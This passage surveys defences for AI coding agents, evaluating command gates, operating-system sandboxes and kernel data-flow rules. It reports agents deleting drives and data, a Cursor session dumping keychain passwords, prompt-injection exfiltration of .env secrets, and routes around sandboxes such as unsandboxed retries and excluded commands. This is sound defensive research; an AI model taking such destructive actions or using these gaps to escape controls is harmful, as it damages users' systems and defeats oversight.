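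CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form without running it. It removes unnecessary wrappers, such as a shell used only to start another command, and decodes simple obfuscation. A parser then turns the result into a tree that shows which programs the command starts, what arguments they receive and how the parts connect. If the parser fails and the command contains a high-risk term, CARE denies the command.

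CARE then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it depends on | Examples of published values |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The kind of program and its options | 0 for reading a file, 0.15 for moving one, 0.40 for a network transfer, 1.00 for formatting a disk |
| Path | The files involved, and whether the command reads or writes them | 0 in the project folder, 0.10 for reading system settings, 0.70 for changing them, 0.85 for touching stored cloud credentials |
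| Pattern | The strongest match among 139 known risky patterns | The rule's confidence, multiplied by 1.00, 0.85 or 0.60 depending on its source |
| Structure | How the parts fit together | 0.05 for an ordinary pipe between programs, 1.00 for a pipe that feeds text to an interpreter to run |

The path score treats reading and writing differently because programs routinely read system files for harmless reasons. Stored credentials are an exception, since reading them is itself a risk. Most of the patterns come from MITRE ATT&CK and GTFOBins, a public list of ordinary Unix programs that attackers misuse. CARE gives less weight to the 16 patterns that its designers added.

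A weighted sum combines the scores:

*score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure*

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. One of its designers' examples is a disguised command to delete everything in `/var/log`, where Linux keeps its logs. Once CARE has removed the disguise, the command scores 0.95 for meaning, 1 for path, 1 for pattern and 0.90 for structure:

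*0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.975*

This is far above 0.35, so CARE denies it without consulting the model.

A second example command uses `rsync`, a file-copying program, to send a finished build to another computer. It scores 0.40 for meaning because it is a network transfer, and 0.75 for matching a pattern for transfers between machines. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial. CARE passes the command to the model, which allows it.

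CARE immediately denies a command between the two thresholds, without sending it to the model, if the command writes to a protected location, touches a stored secret, strongly matches a pattern from a public catalogue, or scores at least 0.70 for meaning in a high-risk category. For the rest, CARE gives the model the command, its score and the rules it matched, with instructions to deny the command when uncertain.

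The published values suggest how CARE would treat the cases in earlier sections. A plain `curl` request scores 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, and a move within the project scores 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. Unless an option or a known pattern raised these scores, CARE would have allowed both the PocketOS deletion and the moves in the Gemini CLI case. Uploading a stored credential with `curl` adds 0.3 × 0.85 for the path, for a total of 0.375, which is enough for a denial. CARE would stop the theft in the documentation example if its list of secrets included `.env`.

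### How well CARE works

The main test used the same 549 commands as the test of the 22 text patterns. Liu and colleagues compared CARE with several alternatives. OpenClaw4Layer is their own version of a published set of rules for the OpenClaw agent. LLMJudge is a general coding model that they told to act as a security analyst. Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 are safety models from IBM and Meta that were not built for shell commands.

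| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Average time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| LLMJudge | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.55% | 1.22% | 50.23 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE, rules only | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with model | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

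Granite Guardian caught more dangerous commands than CARE, but it blocked nearly half of the harmless ones. The models ran on a server with four high-end graphics processors, so they would be slower on an ordinary laptop.

The model contributed little to CARE's result. It received 23 of the 549 commands and changed the outcome for three, all harmless `rsync` transfers. This reduced false positives from six to three, a difference that was not statistically significant.

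In a separate test, an agent had up to five turns to complete each of 300 harmless shell tasks. It completed 65.33% of them both with no gate and with CARE, which refused four commands in total. With LLMJudge, which refused 176 commands, it completed 57.67%.

Liu and colleagues removed one score at a time from the rules-only version of CARE to see which ones mattered. Detection fell from 75.91% to 42.27% without the meaning score, 52.73% without the path score, 60.91% without the score for known attack patterns and 73.18% without the structure score. The attack patterns, which are the part most like a traditional deny list, therefore mattered less than the meaning and path scores, which cover what a command does and where. Lowering the bottom threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection to 96.82%, but it also raised false positives to 23.10%.

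CARE did worse on new data. The published scores imply a detection rate of about 59% on GTFOBins commands whose programs did not appear in CARE's rules, and about 54% on exploit code from Exploit-DB, a public archive. False positives rose to 13.04% and 8.13% respectively, partly because some harmless commands contained alarming words such as `rm`. On the exploit code, the 22 text patterns did better than CARE, with about 70% detection and 1.63% false positives. Liu and colleagues explain that such code tends to contain the same few destructive phrases, which a simple search can find.

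The last test used 600 commands that a coding model wrote when asked to carry out attacks. With no gate, 74.83% of them ran successfully in an isolated environment. CARE's rules alone reduced this to 37.33%. Adding the model raised it to 52.50%, because the model allowed commands that the rules had flagged. The same model had written the attacks, which may have made it more likely to allow them. A company worried about attacks may therefore prefer the rules-only version, even though it refuses a few more harmless commands.

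The dangerous commands in all these tests came mainly from collections of attacks, so the results are weak evidence about hallucinated commands. CARE also judges one command at a time. If an agent downloads a file, makes it executable and then runs it in three separate commands, CARE has no record that connects them.

### A model with written rules

A general language model can judge a command from a broad instruction to block anything dangerous, as LLMJudge did. A company can also write specific rules and use a model to determine which apply. Beno tested this second approach with decision models, a new kind of model that takes a set of questions and returns a probability for each without writing text. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is building such a gate and used the study to choose its models.

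The study used 2,643 synthetic tool calls, including shell commands and file edits. One AI model wrote and labelled them, and another relabelled them without access to the first set of labels. Some harmless calls, such as a trial run of a deletion or a move to the trash, closely resembled harmful ones. Beno set aside 1,108 calls for the main test and asked each model tested whether the calls matched any of 23 rules, such as one against permanently deleting data.

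When each rule was a single sentence, the eight best models caught 85–90% of the hazards but also interrupted 12–32% of the harmless actions. Each action has to pass all 23 rules, so even a low error rate per rule can add up to many interruptions.

Beno then added examples and counterexamples to each rule to show its limits. All 23 models still available for this comparison caught more hazards, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. Jev 1.14, the model that Agent Approve chose, caught 98.2% of hazards, up from 89.3%. It interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions (4.8%), down from 77 (30.6%). It typically answered in 120 milliseconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests.

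When Beno replaced the names of particular commands in the examples with general descriptions, detection by the ten strongest models changed by half a point or less. Three strong models also did about as well when Beno wrote the same limits as ordinary paragraphs. This suggests that a team can improve a rule just by spelling out what it covers. A rule on permanent deletion could state, for example, that it doesn't apply to moving files to the trash.

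The study may overstate these gains because its labels followed the detailed version of each rule, so a model given only the one-sentence version could lose points for interpreting it reasonably. On 16 new scenarios, Jev still did better with the examples, but its detection rate was 95.6% and it interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions. Some calls contained instructions aimed at the model, but Beno does not claim that the models would withstand a determined attacker. Truncating long actions to 16 KiB lowered detection by 9–39 points on most models, though only 20 actions were long enough for that test. A gate that shortens its input to save money could therefore miss a harmful line at the end of a script.

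### Same command, different permission

Better rules can't settle whether a particular user authorised a particular action. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the operation the same and changing only the evidence of permission. For instance, an identical refund request, with the same amount and recipient, is allowed while the customer-service agent has authority to issue it, but not after someone has withdrawn that authority.

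The researchers wrote 50 scenarios, each with two versions in which the operation was authorised and two in which it was not, so a gate that always allows or always blocks would get half of the 200 versions right. Three security experts labelled every version and initially agreed on 186.

Two models, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's Safeguard, made no mistakes on the 160 versions in the test set. Qwen3.5-27B is a general model, while Safeguard applies a policy supplied by its user. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed all 80 authorised operations but also 72 of the 80 unauthorised ones. Most of the unauthorised requests, such as one for an unauthorised refund, contained nothing offensive or dangerous.

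The researchers gave the models a written policy and the relevant evidence for every request, so the perfect scores don't mean that the problem is solved. A gate for coding agents often has to work out permission from a sentence such as "clean up my branches". Auto mode did badly when Ji and colleagues tested it on requests of this kind. In the PocketOS case, the token worked, but nothing showed that the agent had permission to use it for that task. A company can make permissions easier to judge by recording them explicitly, for example by listing which storage volumes an agent may delete during a task.

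Jing and colleagues also found that a malfunctioning gate can seem strict. They asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to return findings and supporting evidence along with its decision. In repeated runs, at least 117 of its 160 answers did not follow the required format, and the gate blocked the operation each time. In an earlier run, this setup let through no unauthorised operations but completed only 10 of the 80 authorised ones. When software forced the answers into the right format, the gate still let through no unauthorised operations and completed 71 of the authorised ones. Anyone testing a gate should count unusable answers separately from refusals.

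Adding a second model can also make a gate worse. In a larger test with 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Also requiring Safeguard's approval removed the one wrong approval but blocked another 171 legitimate requests. That might be acceptable for payments, but developers would probably turn off a gate that refused so many of their everyday commands.

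### Running exactly what the gate checked

A gate and a shell can interpret the same text differently, so a gate may approve one action while the shell carries out another. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) proposes ShellPlan, which interprets the command only once. It turns the text into a plan that lists the programs to start and the arguments for each. It then checks those arguments against a description of what each program may do, because a program that normally only reads files may have an option that writes them. If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts the programs through the `execve` system call, without giving the text to a shell.

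To make this possible, ShellPlan accepts only a limited part of Bash. It refers all other commands to the user, even harmless ones.

In Li's tests with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a gate and in none with ShellPlan. The check took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task. But the agents completed only 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, compared with 93 without a gate. The losses were mostly among smaller models. With ShellPlan, six leading models completed 56 of their 60 tasks, including all 36 standard development tasks, while the other four completed 18 of 40. The stronger models were presumably better at rewriting a command in a form ShellPlan accepts.

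ShellPlan also has trouble with commands that depend on an earlier change of directory, which are common in real projects. It doesn't work on Windows, where the empty-folder case happened. A Windows version could avoid that quoting error by passing the path as a single argument, but it would need its own way to delete folders, since `rmdir` is built into `cmd.exe`.

Interpreting a command only once doesn't help when the command itself is the mistake. If a company's policy had allowed the `curl` request that deleted PocketOS' data, ShellPlan would have sent it exactly as the agent wrote it.

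## Limits enforced by the operating system

A command gate checks a command before it runs. The operating system can also limit what the command can access while it is running. If a process may write only to `~/work/shop`, the kernel blocks it from changing `~/.zshrc`, whether the agent was following a hidden instruction, had made a mistake or was doing what the user wanted.

The limits also apply to any program the command starts. Anthropic says its sandbox for Claude Code covers scripts, programs and subprocesses as well as the agent's direct actions. In the joke example, the sandbox would apply to every file the script opened and every connection it made.

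### Mechanisms on Linux, macOS and Windows

Linux has several mechanisms for restricting programs, and sandboxes often combine them. One of these, Landlock, lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights. The program lists the folders and network ports it may use, and the kernel denies other access of the same kinds (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). Every process it starts afterwards inherits the limits, and a process can add limits but can't remove them. The network rules specify ports but not addresses, so a rule that allows port 443, which encrypted websites use, also allows connections to an attacker's website on that port. Older kernels support fewer kinds of limit, and the sample code in the documentation skips any that the kernel doesn't support, so a company should check which limits are in force.

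Seccomp filters system calls by type. A program that doesn't need the network can give up the call that creates a network socket. The filter can't read the text of a file path, so it can't block access to one file while allowing access to another.

Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system, such as its own set of folders or its own network. A process whose network namespace has no outside connection can't reach the internet directly.

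eBPF runs small custom programs inside the kernel. As Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, explain, these programs can attach to events such as system calls without any change to the kernel's source code. Some only record events, while others can refuse them.

On macOS, coding agents can use Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the system. Claude Code uses it to restrict file access and to block all network connections except those to its own proxy, a program that forwards approved traffic. The sandbox also blocks Apple Events, messages that one application uses to control another, because a sandboxed command could otherwise use them to launch an application outside the sandbox.

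Windows can confine programs too, for example in an AppContainer, but Claude Code has no sandbox for commands that run directly on Windows. Anthropic tells Windows users to run it in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL2), a container or a virtual machine. In WSL2, however, a Linux command can start Windows programs such as `cmd.exe` on the host, and Anthropic says that blocking this requires an optional seccomp filter. Without the filter, a command in the sandbox could still start the Windows shell that wiped the C: drive in the empty-folder case.

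Containers and virtual machines isolate an agent's whole working environment. An ordinary Docker container shares the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape the container. gVisor reduces this risk by handling most system calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Lu and colleagues count 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years and one in user-space kernels such as gVisor, although the counts probably also reflect how many people use and examine each. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which gives stronger protection but makes it harder for an agent to work with files and programs on the host. Willison writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that Anthropic runs its Claude Cowork agent in a full virtual machine on macOS and Windows.

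### The sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a user or administrator turns it on, it applies to shell commands and the processes they start. On Linux, it relies on bubblewrap, a program that sets up namespaces.

| | What a sandboxed command can do by default |
|---|---|
| Write | Change files in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added |
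| Read | Read almost any file the user can, including stored credentials |
| Connect | Reach no address until a setting, the user or auto mode's classifier allows it |

Commands connect to the network through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested host name against the approved list. Programs that don't use the proxy, such as plain `ssh` and most database drivers, can't connect even to an approved host.

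Anthropic lists several things that run outside Claude Code's sandbox, including hooks, local tool servers, and the built-in tools for files and web pages. To put one boundary around all of these, a company has to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine, or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if bubblewrap is missing or the system is unsupported. Administrators can set `failIfUnavailable` to prevent Claude Code from starting in these cases. Errico's AARM specification requires that a compliant system never fail open.

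The sandbox can also hide credentials. If an administrator masks an access token stored in an environment variable, commands receive a placeholder instead. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token only in requests to approved hosts, so a command that sends the placeholder to an attacker doesn't reveal the token. Masking a credential file works similarly on Linux, but on macOS Claude Code blocks access to the file.

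### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA recommends nine controls for coding agents and considers three of them mandatory. The recommendations are based on the experience of its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| **Mandatory** | |
| Block network connections except to approved destinations | Theft of secrets and source code, and remote access by an attacker |
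| Block writes outside the workspace | Code added to startup files, settings that redirect data, and replaced copies of programs such as `python` |
| Block writes to agent configuration files, wherever they are | Planted hooks, skills or tool servers, which often run outside the sandbox |
| **Recommended** | |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Searches of the machine for secrets and other information |
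| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts, if possible under a separate account | Hooks, tool servers and startup scripts that would otherwise escape the limits |
| Run the sandbox in a virtual machine | Flaws in the kernel that would expose the host |
| Ask again each time an action would break a limit | One approval that covers later, different actions |
| Supply secrets from outside the sandbox | Leaks of passwords and keys that the agent doesn't need to hold |
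| Clean up or replace sandboxes regularly | A build-up of old code and secrets |

The ban on changing configuration files applies inside the workspace too. If an agent adds a malicious hook to a project's settings and the developer shares the project, the hook can affect everyone who downloads it. NVIDIA says that users should edit these files by hand and that they should not be able to override the ban by approving an agent's change in the code editor.

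It also advises sending DNS lookups, which translate host names into network addresses, only to trusted servers. A program can otherwise hide stolen data in the names it looks up.

NVIDIA argues that operating system limits should make lists of forbidden commands redundant, except as a backup if the sandbox is misconfigured. But its guidance concerns prompt injection and leaves it to the user to deal with an agent's inaccurate output. An agent's own mistakes often destroy files that it must be able to change to do its work, so a command gate is still useful.

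### The theft and the deletion under these limits

In the documentation example, the `.env` file is in the project folder, so NVIDIA's mandatory controls would let a command read it. The network control would then block the upload, whether the agent used `curl` or wrote a script.

The attacker could still use an approved service, which Anthropic describes as a risk with broad domains such as `github.com`. By default, Anthropic's proxy also doesn't decrypt traffic, so a program might name an approved host and reach another one behind it. The sandbox's list of domains doesn't apply to Claude Code's web tool, so the agent could put a password in a web address it fetched if Claude Code's permission rules allowed the request.

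It is therefore safer to block access to the secret as well. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code also passes its rules against reading a file to the operating system, which can then stop Python scripts that those rules normally miss. The sandbox settings alone are not enough because they don't restrict the agent's built-in file reader.

If a sandbox had confined the mistaken `rmdir` command to one project, the kernel would have blocked nearly all the deletions on the C: drive, and the developer would not have had to reinstall Windows. But the command could still have deleted everything in the project if the project had been on that drive.

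Git might not be able to restore the project. Claude Code's sandbox protects the hooks and configuration in the `.git` folder but leaves the rest writable, because commands such as `git commit` need to write there. A mistaken command could therefore delete the project's local history along with its files. The developer needs a copy that the agent can't change, such as a backup outside the workspace. A copy on a Git server also helps if the agent has no credential for deleting it.

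Folder limits would not have saved the images or the files in the Gemini CLI case, because the users had asked the agents to move or rename those files. At PocketOS, blocking unapproved addresses would have helped only if the hosting provider had not been on the approved list. Blocking reads outside the workspace might have kept the token from the agent, depending on where the token was stored.

### What the kernel and a hook each miss

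The kernel receives every system call, but not the reason for it. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that a prompt injection in a tool's response is well-formed data and violates no rule about system calls. Similarly, when an agent writes a file based on false information, the kernel receives an ordinary write request.

A hook has the opposite weakness: it may have the conversation behind a command, but it can miss what a child process does later.

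Errico compares several places where software could check an agent's actions. These are his own ratings, not measurements.

| Where the check runs | Resistance to bypass | Information about what the action means | Information about the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | High | High | Limited |
| Code inside the agent program | Medium | Very high | Full |
| The kernel | Very high | Low | None |

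The gateway does not cover shell commands or direct access to local files, so it matters less for the agents discussed here.

Errico argues that kernel monitoring alone cannot satisfy AARM. The kernel can enforce a fixed ban, such as blocking access to a certain file or address, but it can't determine whether an action fits the user's request. Errico would therefore use the kernel as a backstop for a control that can read the user's conversation with the agent.

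AARM also includes the option to defer an unclear action until more information arrives. For example, an agent may try to replace a password outside the usual maintenance period, which could be legitimate or the start of an attack. The kernel could flag the action, but a person or system with more context would have to decide whether to allow it.

This argument is convincing about authorisation, but Errico goes too far when he says the kernel can't determine whether an agent is sending data out after reading sensitive files. Software in the kernel can keep a record of earlier events. Lu and colleagues designed ClawLess, a sandbox for agents, to support a rule that lets an agent use the network normally until it reads a sensitive file, then permanently stops it from sending data over the network. Enforcing the rule doesn't require judging why the agent read the file, but the rule also blocks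 uploads that the user wanted.

### How ActPlane follows data

ActPlane, built by Zheng and colleagues, puts this kind of memory into the Linux kernel. A privileged process loads the rules before the agent starts, and an eBPF program checks them when processes start, use files or connect to a network. A rule for the `.env` example might look like this:

```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"
rule keep-secrets-local:
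  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "Secrets from .env must stay on this machine."
```

The first line gives every `.env` file the label SECRET. Labels then spread as processes read and write. If *L(p)* is the set of labels on a process and *L(f)* the set on a file, the updates are:

- when the process reads the file: *L(p) ← L(p) ∪ L(f)*
- when the process writes the file: *L(f) ← L(f) ∪ L(p)*

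The symbol ∪ means that the result contains the labels from both sets. A new process inherits its parent's labels, and network endpoints can carry labels too.

Suppose a script reads `.env` and saves an encoded copy in `notes.txt`. An hour later, another program reads `notes.txt` and tries to connect to a server. The kernel blocks the connection because the program received the SECRET label from `notes.txt`, even though it never opened `.env`. To catch this, a tool-call check would have to connect two harmless-looking commands and recognize the encoding.

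A label records only that secret data may have reached a process. A process that reads `.env` and then writes an unrelated log file passes the label to the log, so labels can spread until they block normal work. If the agent program itself read `.env`, the example rule would also stop it from reaching a model on a remote server. A practical version of the rule needs an exception for the model provider, which may then receive the secret.

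Rules can also depend on the order of events. The full version of ActPlane's rule about testing before a commit allows the commit only if `go test` has succeeded since the last change to a Go source file. If the agent edits such a file after testing, it must run the tests again before committing.

A rule can have one of three effects. `block` refuses a system call before it takes effect, `kill` ends the process after the operation, and `notify` only sends the agent a message. `block` is the safest choice for deletions and uploads because the harm may be immediate.

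A hook sends the agent the reason written in the rule, such as an instruction to run the tests first, instead of just "Permission denied". The kernel still enforces the rule if the hook fails. An agent can add rules for itself or for agents it starts, but it can't weaken the rules it inherited.

### Tests of ActPlane

Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules from 15 software projects. For each rule, a model wrote two short coding sessions that obeyed it and three that broke it. One violation used a direct tool call, one used a script, and one was hidden in another file with a harmless-looking starting point. An agent replayed each session and then had up to five more steps to respond to any intervention.

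A violation counted as resolved if the control detected it and alerted the agent, and the agent then moved towards compliance. A language model judged the results, and the researchers reviewed a sample.

| Control | Violations resolved, of 114 | Harmless sessions wrongly interrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model checking each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
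| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without reasons | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three controls on tool calls, and 3.2 times as many as a version of ActPlane that gave no reasons. The difference was largest for scripts and hidden actions, where checks on tool calls caught few violations or almost none.

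ActPlane detected about 77% of violations in the version that gives the agent reasons and 75% in the version that doesn't. Once a violation was detected, the agent complied in 97.7% of cases with reasons and 31.4% without them. This is better evidence for explaining refusals than Airlock has published for its steering feature. However, many ActPlane rules only send a message, which can do little without a reason, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of explaining a block.

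ActPlane wrongly interrupted 18 of the 76 harmless sessions, or about 24%. The researchers had designed these sessions to come close to breaking a rule, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower. Another model had translated the rules from ordinary language, and nearly all the wrongful interruptions came from rules it had made too broad. It had also made some rules too narrow, which caused ActPlane to miss violations. After the model saw the 28 misses and revised the rules, ActPlane resolved 26 of them. This test reused the same sessions, so it doesn't show how the revised rules would handle new ones.

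The slowdown was small. With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's work took 1.9% longer and building the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the added time was at most 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so the results don't include the time an agent needs to respond to a refusal.

In a separate safety test, an agent attempted 361 workplace tasks designed to require an unsafe action, such as leaking credentials or wiping system settings. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those, or 74%. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely on its own.

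These tasks suited ActPlane because a model wrote the rules for each one from its description, which often named the dangerous file or command. In a prompt injection, the dangerous instruction arrives after the agent has started, and in the empty-folder case nobody had mentioned the C: drive. A company would need general rules for both, and the test doesn't show how well those would work.

The 28 missed cases included harmful messages, unsafe text inside files and changes made within another service, such as a database. The PocketOS deletion also happened inside another service. ActPlane's stated exclusions include file contents, attacks on the kernel and side channels, which leak information indirectly. A rule that names `git` can also miss another program that does the same job, although the kernel can still observe that program's file writes and connections.

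### Approving a command without removing its limits

After the sandbox blocks a command, an agent may ask to run it outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the user often has to approve this retry, but Anthropic says an existing rule allowing `curl` also lets it run outside the sandbox without a prompt. A developer who wrote that rule to avoid repeated prompts has also given up the network limits for `curl`. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, the retry needs no approval.

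Approval should let a command run within the limits but never switch them off. Anthropic's study of paid testers showed that people often approve dangerous commands. If a developer approved the faulty `rmdir` by mistake, a sandbox could still protect the rest of the drive.

Some legitimate commands need more access than the sandbox gives them. Claude Code's auto mode has a suitable method for network access. The agent names the additional hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews them with the command, and an approval opens those hosts for that command only. File limits and any bans on particular hosts still apply. A company could grant access to folders in the same way, while following NVIDIA's advice that no approval should open its most sensitive files.

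An administrator can prevent unsandboxed retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false in Claude Code's managed settings. Commands listed in `excludedCommands` still always run outside the sandbox. Developers can add to that list in their own settings, and Anthropic provides no way to lock it centrally. Excluding `docker compose`, for example, would let an agent write a file of Docker instructions and then run them outside the sandbox. Administrators should therefore check developers' machines for excluded commands. If a command can't work in the sandbox, the developer can read it and run it in a separate terminal.

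## Testing the controls, moving to blocking and handling alerts

A new control can interrupt legitimate work. Security teams therefore usually run it in audit mode first, review what it detects, turn on blocking for the clearest cases, and extend blocking later.

### From audit mode to blocking

Microsoft recommends starting Defender's agent protection in audit mode on a few devices where people actively use supported agents. The team reviews the alerts for one to two weeks and sends any false positives to Microsoft. The team then extends audit mode to more groups of devices and switches a group to block mode once the alerts are accurate enough to act on.

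Defender marks alerts as informational in audit mode and rates them from low to critical in block mode. This keeps a trial in audit mode from flooding the analysts' queue, but a real theft during the trial would also produce only an informational alert. Someone should read these alerts daily, and the company should keep its existing EDR blocks and sandbox limits in force throughout the trial.

*Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* advises companies to check, before they turn on blocking widely, that their agents use Defender's hooks and that a suspicious prompt raises the expected alert. Developers should know what a block looks like, and analysts should know how to investigate one.

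*Look Before You Leap* (2026) shows how to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. It tests a checker for invalid shell commands, such as those with broken syntax or an option that the program doesn't have. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the full checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm involved a real option that the checker had failed to extract from the program's documentation. When only the exact checks could block commands, the checker stopped half of the invalid commands and none of the valid ones. Doubtful options produced a warning instead, which appeared on 7.0% of valid commands. Invalid commands often just fail, so these figures don't measure how much harm the checker prevents, but a team can still divide its own rules into those that block and those that warn.

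In the laptop policy described earlier, the rules on stored passwords, startup files and the agent's own settings are good candidates for early blocking because they need little interpretation. The list of approved network addresses should stay in audit mode longer because a team has to learn which addresses its developers need.

Teams should also count mistaken blocks separately from mistaken alerts. *SkillGate* (2026), which tests tools for finding malicious agent skills, uses a "block-grade" false-positive rate that counts only harmless files a tool flags severely enough for a company to block them.

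Each move to wider blocking needs its own trial. *Parallax* (2026) tested an agent control system on 50 legitimate actions, including `npm install`, `make build` and `docker compose up`. The default settings blocked none of them, while the strictest settings blocked 18. A classifier trained on prompt injection text caused 14 of those blocks by misjudging actions such as writing a file or sending an email. The test is only weak evidence that the default settings rarely block legitimate actions, because a control that wrongly blocked 5% of them would still have about an 8% chance of allowing all 50.

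Few organisations seem to have reached automatic blocking. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which received 418 responses. Only 11% said they automatically block an agent's action when it exceeds its scope. Another 38% said they require a person's approval, and 24% said they require a log entry. Token Security, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The answers cover agents of all kinds, including many that run no commands on endpoints.

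### Harmless tests for both kinds of command

The test prompt on jeffreyappel.nl triggers Defender's check on the user's prompt. It doesn't show whether Defender would find hidden instructions in a web page. A team can test that by copying Microsoft's documentation example with nothing real at stake:

1. On a spare machine, create a project whose `.env` file contains only made-up passwords.
2. Put a documentation page on an internal server, with hidden text that tells the agent to post `.env` to a second server the team controls.
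3. Ask the agent an ordinary question that requires it to read the page.
4. Look for the made-up passwords on the second server, then check the alerts and the agent's log.

The most important result is whether the passwords arrived. ARMO, a security vendor, criticises scanners that judge such a test by the model's reply, because the consequence comes after the reply. It also cites MITRE guidance to run each test several times, since a model's responses vary, and to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

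A recent model may ignore the hidden text, as the Claude models nearly always did in Trajectory Labs' tests. The passwords then stay on the machine, but the team hasn't learned whether its command gate works. The team can test the gate separately by sending it a saved tool call that contains the `curl` command.

It is difficult to make a model hallucinate on demand, so for the other kind of failure the team should stage the command instead of the false belief. To imitate the Gemini CLI case, it can create two text files in a folder that contains nothing called `archive`, then have the agent run a script with these lines:

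```
mv a.txt archive
mv b.txt archive
```

The second line would overwrite the first file, so under the laptop policy the control should prompt the user before running it. The test passes if the contents of both files remain intact until the user answers.

A second test imitates the empty-folder case, where the command's text named one folder and Windows acted on another:

`rm -r ~/work/shop/build/../../decoy`

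Each `..` goes up one folder, so this command deletes `~/work/decoy`, a folder of dummy files outside the project. A control that checks only the start of the path would wrongly treat it as a project folder. The team should run both tests on a virtual machine with no real data, in case the control fails.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

In its main test, CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 0.91% of the harmless ones. Of its 170 blocks, 167 (98%) were correct. But 40% of the commands in the test were dangerous, presumably a far higher share than in ordinary development work.

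Suppose a company's agents issue 10,000 commands, of which 10 are harmful. At the same rates, CARE would catch about 8 of the harmful commands and block about 91 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about one block in 13 would be right. In general, for *N* commands of which *h* are harmful, with a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*:

*share of blocks that are right = d × h / (d × h + f × (N − h))*

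| Of 10,000 commands | 10 harmful | 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands blocked | About 8 | About 76 |
| Harmful commands missed | About 2 | About 24 |
| Harmless commands blocked | About 91 | About 90 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 7.7%, or one in 13 | 45.7%, or nearly one in two |

The gate is equally accurate in both columns. Liu and colleagues warn that results on their balanced test sets don't carry over directly to real use, and that nobody can work out the true ratio of safe to dangerous commands from public collections.

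The 0.91% is also uncertain because it comes from 3 mistakes on 329 harmless commands. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 2.6%, which would mean 30 to 260 wrong blocks in the example.

When harmful commands are this rare, a team gains more from reducing false positives than from catching the last few harmful commands. If CARE caught all 10 but blocked 0.91% of harmless commands, only one in ten blocked commands would be harmful. If it kept its current detection rate but blocked only 0.1% of harmless commands, about four in ten blocked commands would be harmful. Lowering CARE's bottom threshold to 0.10 would catch nearly all 10 harmful commands but block about 2,300 harmless ones.

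A team can also apply its stricter checks to fewer commands. Suppose the 10 harmful commands are all among 1,000 that delete files, use credentials or contact new addresses. Checking only those 1,000 would give about 8 correct blocks and 9 mistaken ones. The real result would probably be worse, because harmless commands in this group look more like harmful ones.

The acceptable number of mistakes depends on how much disruption each one causes. Twelve unnecessary questions are worth it to save a C: drive if a developer can answer each in a few seconds, but twelve mistaken blocks are much harder to justify if each requires a support ticket. For doubtful commands, asking the developer or raising an alert may be better than blocking, provided the questions stay rare enough for people to read them.

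A company can measure its own false positives in audit mode by reviewing every command the control flagged. Audit mode is much less useful for finding harmful commands that the control allowed. In the first example, only 2 of about 9,900 allowed commands are harmful, so a reviewer who reads a random 500 will probably find neither. The staged tests are a more practical way to look for gaps.

### Tuning the rules a company already has

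Agents can also set off existing EDR rules during normal work. Sophos expects that some of these rules will need tuning for known harmless agents.

A team could group Codex's repeated attempts to download Python into one low-priority alert, because all of the commands fetched an installer from the official Python website. The team could raise the priority if the address changed or the downloaded file lacked a valid signature, and could keep blocking downloads with `certutil`. Tuning the alert by address and file is safer than exempting everything an agent starts.

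Rules on saved passwords and startup items should apply to both agents and people. The security company Elastic reviewed a case in which a Cursor session tried to dump decrypted passwords from the macOS keychain and search them for login tokens to other services. Endpoint controls blocked the attempt.

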